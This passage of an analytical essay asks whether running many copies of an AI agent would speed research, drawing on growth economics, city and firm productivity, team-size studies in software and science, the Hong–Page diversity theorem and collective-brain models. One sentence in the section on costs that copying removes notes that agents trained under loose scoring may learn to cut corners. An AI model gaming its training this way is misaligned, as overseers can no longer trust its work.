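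The choice of data affects β just as much. The patent studies in the 2022 collection imply values between about −0.4 and 1, far below the 3.1 that Bloom and colleagues inferred from productivity. Fort and her co-authors found the same gap between patents and growth. The value of β also changes the long-run forecast, since a permanent doubling of researchers would eventually make technology four times as advanced with Kremer's values but only 25% more advanced with Bloom's.

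### Would doubling the population speed up growth?

In the 2024 interview *Tyler Cowen*, Patel asked Cowen, an economist who doubts that AI will cause explosive growth, to forget about AI and imagine that the world's population doubled tomorrow. Cowen was not sure that the growth rate would noticeably change. He called Jones's theory "far too much a one-factor model". The world's effective population had already grown enormously as poor countries became richer, he said, yet many fields had not become more innovative, and until about 2020 most had become less so. He also cited Renaissance Florence, which had perhaps 60,000 people and whose art is still famous because its best people and institutions were so good.

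Patel asked whether the world could have today's economy with a tenth of its people. Cowen said no, but argued that increasing the population wouldn't have an equally large effect. He compared this to companies, which often collapse when they shrink too far but don't improve in proportion when they expand. Cowen expected AI to add about half a percentage point a year to economic growth, which would make the economy about 22% larger after 40 years than it would otherwise be.

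Jones had set out the growth economists' answer a year earlier. In his accounting, population growth contributed only 0.3 percentage points of America's 2% annual growth in income per person since the 1950s. A rising share of people and money going into research contributed 0.7 points, better education 0.5, better use of people's talents 0.3, and a larger share of the population in work 0.2. In the very long run, growth depends entirely on population growth, because the other improvements must eventually stop. In 1960, for example, 94% of American doctors, lawyers and managers were white men. Opening those jobs to everyone else raised output, but that gain can't be repeated.

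The theory also predicts much of what Cowen observes. If ideas get harder to find, a growing research population may be just enough to keep growth steady, as it was for computer chips. After a one-off doubling of that population, with a λ of 1 and Bloom's β, technology would at first improve by 2.8% a year instead of 1.4%. The rate would fall to about 1.9% after 16 years and keep falling towards 1.4%. With a λ of 0.2 and the same ratio of λ to β, the rate would rise only from 1.4% to 1.6%, and few people would notice. The final gain in technology would be 25% in both cases, but it would take much longer with the lower λ.

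So Cowen could be right about the growth rate even if the growth model is correct. But this makes the theory hard to test with trends, because its defenders can explain steady or falling growth by saying that growth would have been slower with fewer people. Florence isn't much of a test either way, since one brilliant city doesn't show how many such cities a larger world would have produced.

### Researchers who arrived from elsewhere

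A better test is an increase in researchers that was unrelated to how promising their field was. Moser, Voena and Waldinger studied one in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014). The Nazis dismissed Jewish chemists from German universities after taking power in 1933, and many of those chemists moved to the United States. Patenting by American inventors then rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields, relative to the fields of other German chemists. The émigrés increased patenting mainly by drawing new people into their fields, rather than by making established inventors more productive.

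*The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) found that when Soviet mathematicians arrived after 1992, Americans whose research overlapped with theirs published less. Some moved to weaker universities or stopped publishing. The newcomers' papers made up for the lost output, but there was no sign that they greatly increased total output. Universities had a limited number of jobs, so the newcomers partly displaced mathematicians already there.

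The two results are consistent if newcomers add most where they bring knowledge that others can build on and where the field can expand. Soviet mathematicians had also learned things that Americans had not, so knowledge alone wasn't enough. Agents compete for computing power, laboratory time and the attention of people who check results, though they don't need professorships.

### From people to copies

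Kremer's larger populations had more inventors partly because they had more people who were unusually lucky or clever. They gained reach as well as throughput, since the best mind among a billion people is likely to be better than the best among a million. Copying a model a thousand times provides more chances for luck, but all the copies are equally clever.

A developer, however, can choose what to copy. In the interview with Cowen, Patel pointed out that if one worker in a thousand is a genius, America's labour force of 164 million contains only 164,000 of them. If a model reached that level, its owner could run more copies than that without waiting for more people to be born, which has no parallel in human history.

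People in a growing population also farmed different soils, worked with different materials and noticed different problems, which agents don't do automatically. They bought things too, and Kremer mentions growth models in which a larger market gives firms more reason to invent. Copies in data centres don't buy products, although cheaper products might lead people to buy more.

Other parts of the record may understate how productive copies would be. *The Ultimate Resource is Peaking* (Kenny, 2023) attributes some of the fall in innovation per researcher to an ageing workforce, the longer training that people need to reach the frontier of knowledge, and the difficulty of working in larger teams. Copies don't age, and a developer pays to train a model only once. If these human problems explain much of the high β, ideas may not get harder to find as quickly for agents as they have for people.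 But agents will face the same decline if it happened because researchers found the easy ideas first.

Some forecasts also assume numbers of agents far outside the range of these data. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* combines Bloom's estimates with a λ of 0.75 and supposes that, once AI does as much research as people, the effective number of researchers grows fivefold a year for a decade. After that decade, technology would be about 50 times as advanced, equivalent to more than 300 years of ordinary progress. At its historical rate of 4.3% a year, research effort took about 38 years to grow fivefold. In that time societies also built the universities, laboratories and firms that put the extra researchers to use. A fivefold increase in one year would leave hardly any time to do the same.

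## The economic record: cities, firms and teams

National research workforces took decades to grow, and much else changed in the meantime. Cities, firms and teams are easier to compare because large and small ones exist side by side. Output per person rises a little with city size. In software teams, output per person may rise at first as the team grows, but several studies find that it falls once the team is large.

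### Cities

Economists measure the advantage of big cities with an elasticity, the percentage by which productivity rises when population or density rises by 1%. Duranton and Puga (2020), in *The Economics of Urban Density*, report a broad consensus on about 0.04 for density, which means that doubling density raises output per worker by 2.8% (2^0.04 ≈ 1.028). Donovan, de Graaff and colleagues (2021), in *Unravelling urban advantages*, pooled 6,684 estimates from 295 studies and found a likely range of 0.027 to 0.064, or 1.9% to 4.5% per doubling. An older review they quote gave 3% to 8%. A town of 10,000 becomes a city of 10 million after about ten doublings, which at 2.8% each add about 32% to output per worker.

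Part of the raw difference between cities arises because able people move to the big ones. In *The Role of Urban Agglomerations for Economic and Productivity Growth*, Ahrend, Lembcke and Schumann found an elasticity of 0.12 among large metropolitan areas in rich countries, but only 0.02 to 0.05 for comparable workers. Adjusting for education isn't enough, since two graduates can differ a lot in ability, so researchers follow the same people as they move. If someone's pay rises when they move to a bigger city, their talent can't be the reason, because they had the same talent before the move.

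Card, Rothstein and Yi (2023), in *Location, Location, Location*, studied earnings records for about 110 million American workers. Pay is about 4.8% higher in a local labour market twice the size, and roughly half of that difference reflects who works there. They also found that people who move to a high-paying area tend to leave one of the better-paying employers in their old area and join one of the worse-paying employers in the new one. Their pay therefore rises by only a little over half of the difference between the two areas, and a study that ignored this change of employer would underestimate what the place contributes.

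Other studies look for changes in density unrelated to local talent. One compared counties that won a large new factory with the runners-up. Duranton and Puga conclude from several such methods that density raises productivity. But it also raises rents and slows traffic, and people in tall buildings typically lose 23 minutes a day to lifts. In Card and colleagues' data, housing costs cancel the whole pay premium. These drawbacks eventually stop cities from growing.

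### What city dwellers gain from each other

Duranton and Puga group the explanations under sharing, matching and learning. Sharing means many firms split the cost of an airport or keep a specialist supplier in business. Matching means a worker with unusual skills has a better chance of finding an employer who needs them in a larger city. Learning means people pick up skills and ideas from those around them.

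Copies already get a form of sharing, because any number of them can use a model that the developer paid to train once. Copies of one model hardly need matching, since any of them can do a given job about as well as any other, though specialised models would need it. Copies would need learning most. They start with the same knowledge, so they can teach each other only after they have tried different things, and what one copy finds out is lost unless that copy writes it down or a developer trains it into the weights.

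The evidence on learning in cities is encouraging, but it suggests that learning takes time. Duranton and Puga describe Spanish data in which about half of the benefit of working in a dense city came immediately. The other half built up with experience, and workers kept it when they left. In Card and colleagues' data, a year's work in one of the ten largest American areas raised young workers' later pay elsewhere by about 3.3%, compared with 1.6% for a year in a smaller area. Chance meetings also play a part. Using phone locations, researchers found that Silicon Valley companies cited each other's patents more when their employees happened to be in the same place more often. Agents have no physical places to meet by chance, so a developer who wants such encounters has to design them.

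Doubling the number of inventors in the same city and field is associated with about 5% more patents per inventor. This does not contradict the low duplication exponents in national patent data, because the city figure concerns where inventors work. An inventor who moves to Silicon Valley increases the number there without changing the world's total.

### Firms and the boss's attention

A firm can hire thousands of people, but whoever sets its direction still has limited time. A manager's span of control is the number of people or projects they can usefully oversee. Firms get round this limit by adding layers of managers. If each manager oversees eight people, 4,096 front-line workers need 512 supervisors, who need 64 managers, who need 8 directors, who need one chief executive.

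Firms lose information at each layer of management. Suppose each layer passes on 90% of what matters about a customer's problem or the firm's plans. After four layers, 66% remains. A fifth layer would let the firm employ eight times as many workers, but would reduce that share to 59%. The firm would produce far more in total but less per worker, and at some size smaller rivals could do the same work more cheaply. Managers may also make the loss worse by protecting their own budgets and careers.

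*AI and the Research Team* (Fourie, 2026) models the same limit in a laboratory. The leader divides a fixed stock of judgment, *C*, among projects, and the laboratory carries out an amount of work, *X*, such as coding and experiments. With Fourie's benchmark figures, output is *C*^0.4 × *X*^0.6, so it grows more slowly than the work unless judgment grows too, as when more workers share the same machines. Patel's idea of replacing middle managers with copies of the chief executive would multiply the judgment. This should work well when the projects are separate, but a thousand copies of one research director may all pick the same promising experiment.

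Fourie expects human research teams to grow for a while and then shrink. Cheap AI labour lets a laboratory take on more projects, each of which still needs people for some tasks, but AI also takes over a growing share of each project. In the benchmark case, where AI does a task for a tenth of what a person costs, a laboratory employs 2.2 times as many people under its leader when AI does half the tasks, 6.5 times as many when it does 93%, and none when it does all of them.

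Fourie's central forecast is that teams in algebra, number theory and theoretical computer science will stop growing after 2027 or 2028 if nearly everyone adopts AI for nearly everything it can do. So far the data neither support nor contradict this. Preprints by 2,279 research leaders showed no detectable effect of AI on team size through 2025, but researchers' use of coding agents surged only at the end of that year.

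### Brooks's law

The software engineer Frederick Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers need help from people who already understand the project, and everybody has more colleagues to keep up with. A team of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links, because each person can talk to *n* − 1 others and each link joins two people. The last column of the table assumes that each link takes ten minutes a week.

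| People | Links in the team | Links per person | Time each person spends per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 40 minutes |
| 50 | 1,225 | 49 | 8 hours |
| 500 | 124,750 | 499 | 83 hours |

With 500 people, keeping up with everyone else would take twice the working week. Real organisations reduce the number of links between people. If an organisation splits the 500 into 50 groups of ten and only the group leaders talk across groups, 3,475 links remain, about 3% of the total possible. This works if the groups' tasks are nearly independent. Otherwise, people have to learn about other groups' changes second-hand or when something breaks.

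*Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) explains that Brooks favoured "surgical teams", in which a few highly skilled developers make most of the changes and everyone else helps them.

### Team size in open-source software

Open-source projects keep a public record of every change, so researchers can compare a team's size with its output. They have reached opposite conclusions. *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum* (Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi, 2014) found that output typically grew with the number of active developers raised to the power 4/3. Doubling a team would multiply its output by about 2.5. Two years later, Ingo Scholtes and colleagues studied 58 projects and found that output grew more slowly than team size in every one.

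Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, defended the original result. They blamed the choice of projects, since most of theirs had fewer than 50 contributors and all of Scholtes's had more. Gut and Goldman tested this explanation by applying each group's method to the other's projects. This is how many projects had output that grew faster than the team:

| Method | Sornette's projects | Scholtes's projects |
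|---|---|---|
| Sornette's original method | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| The same, keeping results that were not significant | 134 of 148 | 42 of 58 |
| Scholtes's original method | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |
| The same, leaving out the first 330 days | 65 of 150 | 11 of 57 |

The two groups' results differed more because of their methods than because of the projects they studied. Sornette's group apparently dropped every period without a statistically significant result, which tended to remove the periods when team size made little difference. Scholtes's group included each project's first months, when a developer may upload years of private work at once, which looks like a huge output from a tiny team.

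A wide gap remains after correcting both problems, and part of it may come from how the two groups counted people. Sornette's group counted those active in a given five days, while Scholtes's group counted everyone active in the past 295 days. More people turn up and more gets done in a busy week, so the five-day count can make a team look more productive per person when the real cause is a deadline.

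Larger data sets suggest that adding people raises output per person mainly in small teams. Murić and colleagues (2019), in *Collaboration Drives Individual Productivity*, analysed millions of groups and found that output grew faster than team size in groups with fewer than 20 members, though the effect weakened beyond ten. Gote and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, found slight gains per person in projects with fewer than 20 contributors and losses in larger ones. They also found lower productivity where developers more often had to edit other people's code, which happens more in large teams.

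Murić and colleagues also measured how evenly a team shares its work. If five people contribute equally, their measure gives an effective team size of 5. If one of them does 80% of the work and the others do 5% each, it gives 2.2. Among teams with the same headcount, those with a lower effective size were more productive, much as Brooks would have predicted. However, all these studies measure productivity by counting edits, which gives little indication of how useful the software is. Volunteers also tend to join projects that are already going well, so high productivity may cause teams to grow as well as result from their growth.

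### Whether small teams have more original ideas

A large team might produce a lot of work but few new ideas. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. It found that large teams tended to develop recent, popular ideas, while small teams drew on older and less common ones and more often disrupted their fields.

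The disruption index depends on how later papers cite a given paper. Some cite it without citing any of the works it was based on, as if it had replaced them. Others cite it together with those works, and a third group cites those works but not the paper. The index is the size of the first group minus the second, divided by the total of all three. If the groups number 60, 20 and 20, the index is 0.4.

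Huang and Xie (2026) argue in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* that the finding is largely an artefact of this formula. Larger teams cite more references, so a later paper is more likely to cite at least one of them. If a later paper has a 5% chance of citing any particular reference, the chance that it cites at least one is 40% with ten references and 87% with forty. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of single authors, disruption rose with team size.

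A new index from the same study compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the results. It rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. In comparisons between a prizewinning or otherwise celebrated paper and an ordinary one, the new index ranked the celebrated paper higher at least 94% of the time. The old index did so between 26% and 79% of the time, depending on the award.

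That test is less convincing than it looks because the new index also favors highly cited papers. A paper with 10,000 citations scores 0.98 against a reference with 100 citations, even if every work that cites the reference also cites the paper. A paper with 10 citations scores only 0.09 against the same reference, even if none of the works citing it also cite the reference. Highly cited papers would therefore score well whether or not they displaced earlier work, and papers by larger teams tend to receive more citations.

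Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, had already defended the 2019 result against earlier critics. They agreed that disruption appears to rise with team size if you count only five years of citations. With ten years or more, disruption fell as team size increased, even after they adjusted for the number of references. In their view, small teams' best work takes longer to get noticed. But Huang and Xie's balanced comparison favoured larger teams over every period from 2 to 30 years, so slow recognition can't be the whole explanation.

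The dispute is about human teams that chose their own size and mostly had fewer than ten members, so it gives no good reason to expect five agents to be more original than fifty, or the reverse.

### When there is more to know

Research teams have grown in almost every field. One theory is that as knowledge accumulates, each person can master a smaller share of it, so researchers specialise and need collaborators. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013), in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, tested this using the collapse of the Soviet Union. Soviet mathematicians were far ahead in some subfields, but their government had kept much of their work from the rest of the world. After 1990, that work became available all at once.

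The researchers compared the three subfields in which Soviet work had been strongest with the three in which it had been weakest, leaving out any paper with a Soviet author. Between the twenty years before 1990 and the twenty years after, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.34 to 1.78 in the strong subfields and from 1.26 to 1.55 in the weak ones. After adjusting for differences between subfields and years, they estimated the extra increase in the strong subfields at 8%. Mathematicians in the strong subfields also cited more Soviet work and published across a narrower range of topics.

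Competition for jobs could also explain the pattern, since Borjas and Doran found that Soviet immigrants displaced some American mathematicians. But the pattern also appeared in Japanese journals, and few Soviet mathematicians moved to Japan. The result is more suggestive than conclusive, because the gap between the subfields took about eight years to become statistically significant, and the effect lost significance when the researchers ranked all 33 subfields on a continuous scale.

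If the theory is right, copies of an AI model need teams less than people do. Copies of a model trained on the whole mathematical literature don't have to specialize in either operator theory or harmonic analysis.

### Costs that copying removes

A firm that copies an agent doesn't have to hire a new worker, train them or settle them into a team, although the copy also inherits any mistaken assumptions in the context it starts with. Copies don't compete for bonuses or promotion, so the firm doesn't need to design pay that stops one department from working against another. They may still need supervision if loosely scored training has taught them to cut corners.

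Somebody still has to decide which parts of a project can proceed separately, and copies that receive the same vague instruction may all start on the same obvious part. The results also have to fit together. If one copy changes how a program stores dates while another writes code that relies on the old format, the program will fail even if both do their own jobs correctly. Tests of agent teams measure how often the agents' changes merge successfully.

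Copies could keep each other informed faster than people can, but Brooks's arithmetic still applies. If 500 agents each read a 1,000-token update from every other agent, each reads 499,000 tokens and the team reads about 250 million. A manager can reduce this by grouping the agents, with the same risk as in a human firm.

The need for checking also grows with the amount of work. If one reviewer can keep up with ten agents, 500 agents need 50 reviewers. The reviewers can be copies too, but they will tend to miss the other copies' usual mistakes. Human reviewers also have blind spots, but they are less likely to share them because they learned their trade in different places and from different people.

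## Human groups: whether diversity and numbers make better problem-solvers

People who learned in different places tend to get stuck at different points in a problem. Hong and Page (2004) turned this observation into a theorem in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. People have cited the theorem in debates about democracy, hiring and science policy.

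### The Hong–Page theorem

In the model, a person takes a candidate solution, such as a design for a petrol engine, and improves it until they get stuck. The next person then carries on from there. The group stops only when every member is stuck on the same design. The main assumptions are:

1. Nobody makes a solution worse.
2. Nobody can reach the best solution from every starting point.
3. For any solution short of the best, somebody in the pool can improve it.
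4. One person has a higher average score than anyone else.

Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a small example that meets all four. Here it is with three engineers and four engine designs, worth 25, 50, 75 and 100 points:

| Starting design | Ann stops at | Ben stops at | Cal stops at |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (25 points) | B | A | B |
| B (50 points) | B | C | B |
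| C (75 points) | D | C | C |
| D (100 points) | D | D | D |
| Average score | 75 | 69 | 69 |

Ann is the best engineer, but she can't improve design B. Her copies can't either, so in this model a thousand Anns still average 75. Ann and Ben together always reach the best design, because Ben can get from B to C and Ann can get from C to the best design. Even Ben and Cal, the two weaker engineers, average 81 as a pair, which beats any number of Anns. (Romaniega writes that a group without the best solver could not outperform the best solver here, but on average Ben and Cal do.) Adding Cal to Ann doesn't help, because he gets stuck on B as well.

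The theorem compares a random group with a group of top performers picked from a much larger random draw. The mathematician Abigail Thompson explains the proof with a die in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). Each face stands for one of six kinds of solver, and kind 1 is the best. A random group of fifty throws will include all six kinds more than 99.9% of the time, and by assumption 3, a group with all six always finds the best solution. In 10,000 throws, kind 1 will turn up about 1,667 times, so the best fifty solvers will all be copies of it. They will all get stuck in the same place and do worse than the random group.

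Hong and Page also ran a simulation without exact copies. They assigned random heights between 0 and 100 to 2,000 points on a circle, and gave each solver three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. A solver moved forward by one of its steps whenever that led somewhere higher, and stopped when none did. With steps of up to 12, the ten best solvers working together reached an average height of 92.6, while ten random ones reached 94.5. With steps of up to 20, the best solvers averaged 93.5 and the random ones 96.1. The best solvers had many of the same step lengths, so they often got stuck at the same points.

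The solvers in this simulation differed little in ability. In one typical run, the best solver working alone scored 87.3 and the worst scored 84.3, so picking solvers at random did the group little harm. Random selection would do far more harm in a job that most applicants can't do at all.

### Thompson's criticism and the replies

Thompson showed that the theorem is false as Hong and Page stated it, because their wording let a solver swap one solution for another of equal value, which doesn't help the group. Ruling out ties fixes this. But she argues that the corrected theorem is trivial, because it assumes that everyone together always succeeds and that the best person alone sometimes fails. It also needs an unlimited supply of clones, so it doesn't apply to an employer choosing among real applicants. She writes that ten copies of an algorithm would paint the same wall of a house ten times,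 which ten people probably wouldn't do.

She also reran the simulation and concluded that randomness, rather than diversity, explained the result. Groups with the highest possible diversity by Hong and Page's measure did worse than the typical random group.

*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* dismisses Thompson's mathematical criticisms as "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to the theorem's validity, though it values her point about randomness. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* disputes that point too. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) tested the point in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. Hong and Page's measure treats the lists 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different, although they contain the same steps. When Grim and colleagues built groups whose members covered as many different step lengths as possible, those groups clearly beat random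 ones. This answers Thompson's point about randomness, but it doesn't make the theorem any less trivial.

Grim and colleagues repeated the original simulation 1,000 times, and the random group won in 97.6% of the runs. But a solver that was among the best on one random landscape was no better than average on the next. The "best" solvers had been lucky, whereas we expect a good engineer to do well on next year's engine too. The researchers therefore made smoother landscapes, in which neighbouring solutions had similar values, and there the same solvers tended to do well repeatedly. Groups of the best now beat random groups, though only slightly (0.760 against 0.756 in one case). When the researchers allowed a much wider range of step lengths, the random groups did better again.

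So whether diversity or ability wins depends on the kind of problem and how many methods are available, and an employer can't learn from the simulations which case applies. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, concludes that the models give no reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, accepts that the theorem doesn't literally apply to realistic cases but thinks its "baton-passing", as when Ben takes over from Ann, is real and useful.

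Thompson's complaint about clones applies less to AI, because a data centre can run fifty copies of the best solver. But Hong and Page's assumption that fifty copies achieve no more than one is too strong. Romaniega points out that a group of Einsteins would divide up the work. He also notes that, under Hong and Page's assumptions, a magic wand that could produce 100 copies of the mathematician Terence Tao to work on the Navier–Stokes problem would be useless.

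Copies of a language model also make some random choices, so they won't all get stuck in the same place. But they will share more sticking points than different models do because their errors are correlated, just as correlated errors reduce the effective number of agents in a vote. A second model that is worse overall can therefore be worth adding if it can get past the points where the first one gets stuck.

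### Do some groups have a higher IQ?

Hong and Page's model leaves out communication, and a real team with the right mix of people may still fail because one person does all the talking. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others, much as people who do well on one part of an IQ test tend to do well on the rest. A single factor accounted for more than 40% of the variation in scores.

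The members' average intelligence correlated with this factor at only 0.15. Their average skill at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes correlated more strongly, at 0.26. Groups scored lower when a few people dominated the conversation. They scored higher when they had more women, largely because women did better on the eyes test. None of these links is strong; a correlation of 0.26, for example, accounts for only about 7% of the differences between groups.

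Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta got very different results in 2017. In three studies with 312 people, individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences in group intelligence, while turn-taking and the number of women made no detectable difference. Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others replied in 2021 with an analysis of 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and how members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. The sample is much larger, but the analysis isn't an independent check, because Woolley was one of the researchers.

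If Bates and Gupta are right, the surest way to improve a team of agents is to use a better model. If Woolley is right, a developer could also gain a lot by changing how the agents take turns and respond to each other, which is easier to do with software than with people. We can't infer much about scale from either side's results, because a group of five is tiny compared with the number of agents a data centre could run.

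### The collective brain

Joseph Henrich, whose work Patel drew on for his picture of an AI firm, thinks that larger and better-connected populations keep and develop more complex skills. This is the "collective brain" hypothesis, and his best-known example is Tasmania. Kremer attributed the island's simple technology to its small population, which produced few inventors. Henrich was more interested in why Tasmanians seem to have lost skills they once had. In the thousands of years after the sea cut them off from Australia, they stopped making bone tools and stopped eating fish.

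Henrich's 2004 model explains how this could happen even if the islanders were as clever as anyone else. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, restate it in a form that is easy to work with. In each generation, all *N* learners try to copy the most skilled person. A typical learner falls short by an amount α, which is larger for harder skills. Learners also vary, by an amount β, so a few do much better than the rest. If their results follow the bell-like but lopsided curve that Zhong and colleagues use (a Gumbel distribution), the best of *N* learners beats the typical one by about β × ln *N*. The expected change in the top level of skill from one generation to the next is then:

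−α + β × (ln *N* + 0.577)

Suppose α is 8 and β is 1. In a population of 5,000, the best learner surpasses the teacher by about 1.1 points on average, and the skill improves over time. In a population of 500, the best learner falls short by about 1.2 points on average, and the skill decays. The skill holds steady at a population of about 1,700. An easier skill, with an α of 4, would survive in a population of about 30, so the model predicts that small populations lose their most difficult skills first.

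AI copies avoid almost all of this kind of loss, so α is close to zero, because a developer can duplicate a file of weights or a saved program without error. When α is 0, the gain per generation is directly proportional to how much learners vary, but it grows only with the logarithm of their number. With a β of 1, a thousand learners gain 7.5 points per generation and a million gain 14.4. If the million vary only half as much, they gain 7.2, which is less than the thousand. The formula also assumes that learners vary independently, so it probably overstates the gain for copies that tend to try the same things.

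Zhong and colleagues apply the model to people who use AI. In one scenario, people let AI do most of their creative work, which halves both their errors and their variety. In the other, they use it mainly for suggestions, which cuts errors by 20% and variety by 5%. The first population starts ahead, but the second overtakes it after 18 generations. Individuals still do better by letting AI do most of the work, so that habit spreads unless groups compete with each other and have strong boundaries. Zhong and colleagues assumed these percentages rather than measuring them, and the scenarios don't cover AI agents working alone.

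### Tests of the collective brain

Laboratory experiments partly support Henrich. In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people play a computer game in which they made simple arrowheads and complex fishing nets. Larger groups lost less of what they had been taught, improved it more often and were more likely to keep both skills. A year later, Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues had chains of ten "generations" pass on image-editing skills. Skill improved from one generation to the next when learners could study the work of five predecessors, but not when they had only one. An earlier experiment with paper aeroplanes found no benefit from having more people to learn from, perhaps because a single example is enough to learn how to make one.

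Field data are more mixed. In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten island societies in Oceania and found that those with more people had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones. But in a 2005 comparison of 20 hunter-gatherer peoples, Mark Collard and colleagues found that the environment predicted the number and complexity of tools, while population size predicted neither. You'd expect this if people need more specialised equipment where a failed hunt could mean starvation. In 2016, Krist Vaesen, Collard and others reviewed the wider evidence and concluded that population size doesn't explain past changes in cultural complexity.

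These findings don't refute the model, because its *N* is the number of people who can learn from each other. A small tribe with many trading partners may have a larger *N* than an isolated tribe twice its size. A count of tools is also a poor measure of skill, since making one good kayak may take more knowledge than making a dozen kinds of digging stick. For the same reasons, census figures aren't reliable evidence for the model either, and the laboratory groups were far too small to show what happens among thousands of people.

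Groups also need some relevant knowledge to solve problems well. In *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution*, Yaman, Tian and Lindström (2025) asked 1,243 people to invent things by combining items, such as a sharp stone and a branch to make an axe. Some saw pictures of the items, and others saw abstract symbols that followed the same rules. The people who saw symbols did no better than chance, even when they could learn from others in their group. In a matching simulation, populations with both social learning and a sense of what things are for made about twice as many discoveries as those with social learning alone.

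Language models have plenty of this kind of knowledge, so a group of agents wouldn't have to guess blindly. But copies share the same knowledge, so they would tend to try the same combinations first.

### Groups that share less

A group that shares everything can also lose its variety. In a 2016 experiment by Derex and Boyd, groups of six mixed ingredients to make virtual medicines. The recipes formed two separate lines, and the best medicines required products from both. When everyone could see everyone else's results, the whole group tended to copy the first good recipe and follow that line. Other groups worked in pairs, and members occasionally moved between pairs. Different pairs followed different lines, and a member who moved could combine the two lines. These partly connected groups were more likely to find the best medicines.

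In a 2018 study, Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and David Lazer varied how often people saw each other's answers as they worked in groups of three to find the shortest route through a set of cities. People who saw each other's answers all the time had good average results but rarely found the shortest route. People who worked alone found it more often but did worse on average. Those who saw each other's answers only now and then got most of both benefits.

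This result doesn't always hold. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had groups of 16 search a virtual map for oil, and the better-connected groups did better, even though slower sharing should have helped in that kind of task. Fast copying does little harm when a promising start usually leads to the best answer, but more when the group has to persist with an approach that looks worse for a while, as in the medicine game.

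This matters for copies because Patel claims that one of their main advantages is being able to share everything at once. If a thousand copies are looking for a new battery material and one gets an encouraging result, all of them could be pursuing it a minute later. Distance, rivalry and slow publication keep some human researchers on unpopular paths without anyone planning it. A developer would have to keep some copies on such paths deliberately, for example by hiding teams' results from each other for the first week.

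What agents share may matter more than how many of them are connected. In *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation*, Colas, Perez and colleagues (2026) simulated ten agents playing a version of Little Alchemy, a game in which players combine items to make new ones, such as water and fire to make steam, with 720 items to find. They had a language model write rules for sharing information and improve them through trial and error. The best set of rules led to 37% more discoveries than the best of five standard patterns, which ranged from no sharing to heavy sharing.

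The researchers then kept the timing, connections and amount of sharing the same but chose at random which memories the agents passed on. The average number of discoveries under the best rules fell from 88 to 67, about the same as with no sharing. Under successful rules, agents sent new discoveries to others who already had the ingredients to use them. Under one set of rules, agents also learned about failed combinations they could try themselves. Several sets divided the agents into specialised groups, and some of these mixed the groups' findings later in the game.

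The rules require reading every agent's memory, which would be intrusive and impractical in a human laboratory but is easy for a company running its own copies. This is an advantage, but the gain was only 16% when the players were language models, and a game with fixed recipes is much simpler than research, where nobody knows in advance which facts will need to be combined.

### Societies of agents

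Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that large gains in intelligence have always come from groups. By their account, primates became more intelligent as they lived in larger groups, language let each generation build on the last, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions do what no single member could. A Sumerian scribe who recorded grain deliveries didn't need to understand the economy his records helped to run. They expect the next leap to come the same way, from billions of people working with hundreds of billions of agents, rather than from one enormous mind. An agent with a hard problem could start new copies of itself, give each a part and combine the results.

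James Evans also co-wrote the paper in which Farrell and Gopnik class large models with markets and bureaucracies. Here he and his colleagues start from a similar idea but reach a much more hopeful conclusion. They reason that if institutions made people so capable, agents could have institutions too.

Evans and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from single models. They report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out something like a debate as they work, raising different viewpoints and using each to question and correct the others. No one trained the models to do this, and prompting them to do more of it made them more accurate on hard problems. This supports the value of argument, but it is weaker evidence that large numbers of agents help. If one model can already produce this kind of debate on its own, a second copy has less to add unless it has different information or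 has tried a different approach.

The historical examples have a similar weakness. The people in those societies had different experiences, and institutions helped combine them. The list also leaves out the many large societies that stagnated or collapsed. Evans and colleagues themselves say that institutions need careful design, and that AI researchers have hardly used what social scientists know about team size, hierarchy and disagreement.

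Petter Holme, who studies networks, replied in a friendly blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. He points out that groups also produce collective stupidity, and suggests that it may now roughly cancel out collective intelligence. If so, collective intelligence brought humanity to its present level of knowledge, and AI learned from the result, but adding more people or agents would not get either much further. Holme doesn't claim to know this is true. He thinks researchers should find out before going ahead, and should stop relying on analogies with human society, since agents may soon work quite differently. He also warns against trusting promises of a breakthrough from people with an interest in it. The three people who wrote the essay he was answering all work with Google.

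Holme's evidence is also weak. He cites diminishing returns in academic science as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't scale, but returns would also diminish if scientists were as sensible as ever and had solved the easier problems first.

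## Experiments that add copies of a model or mix different models

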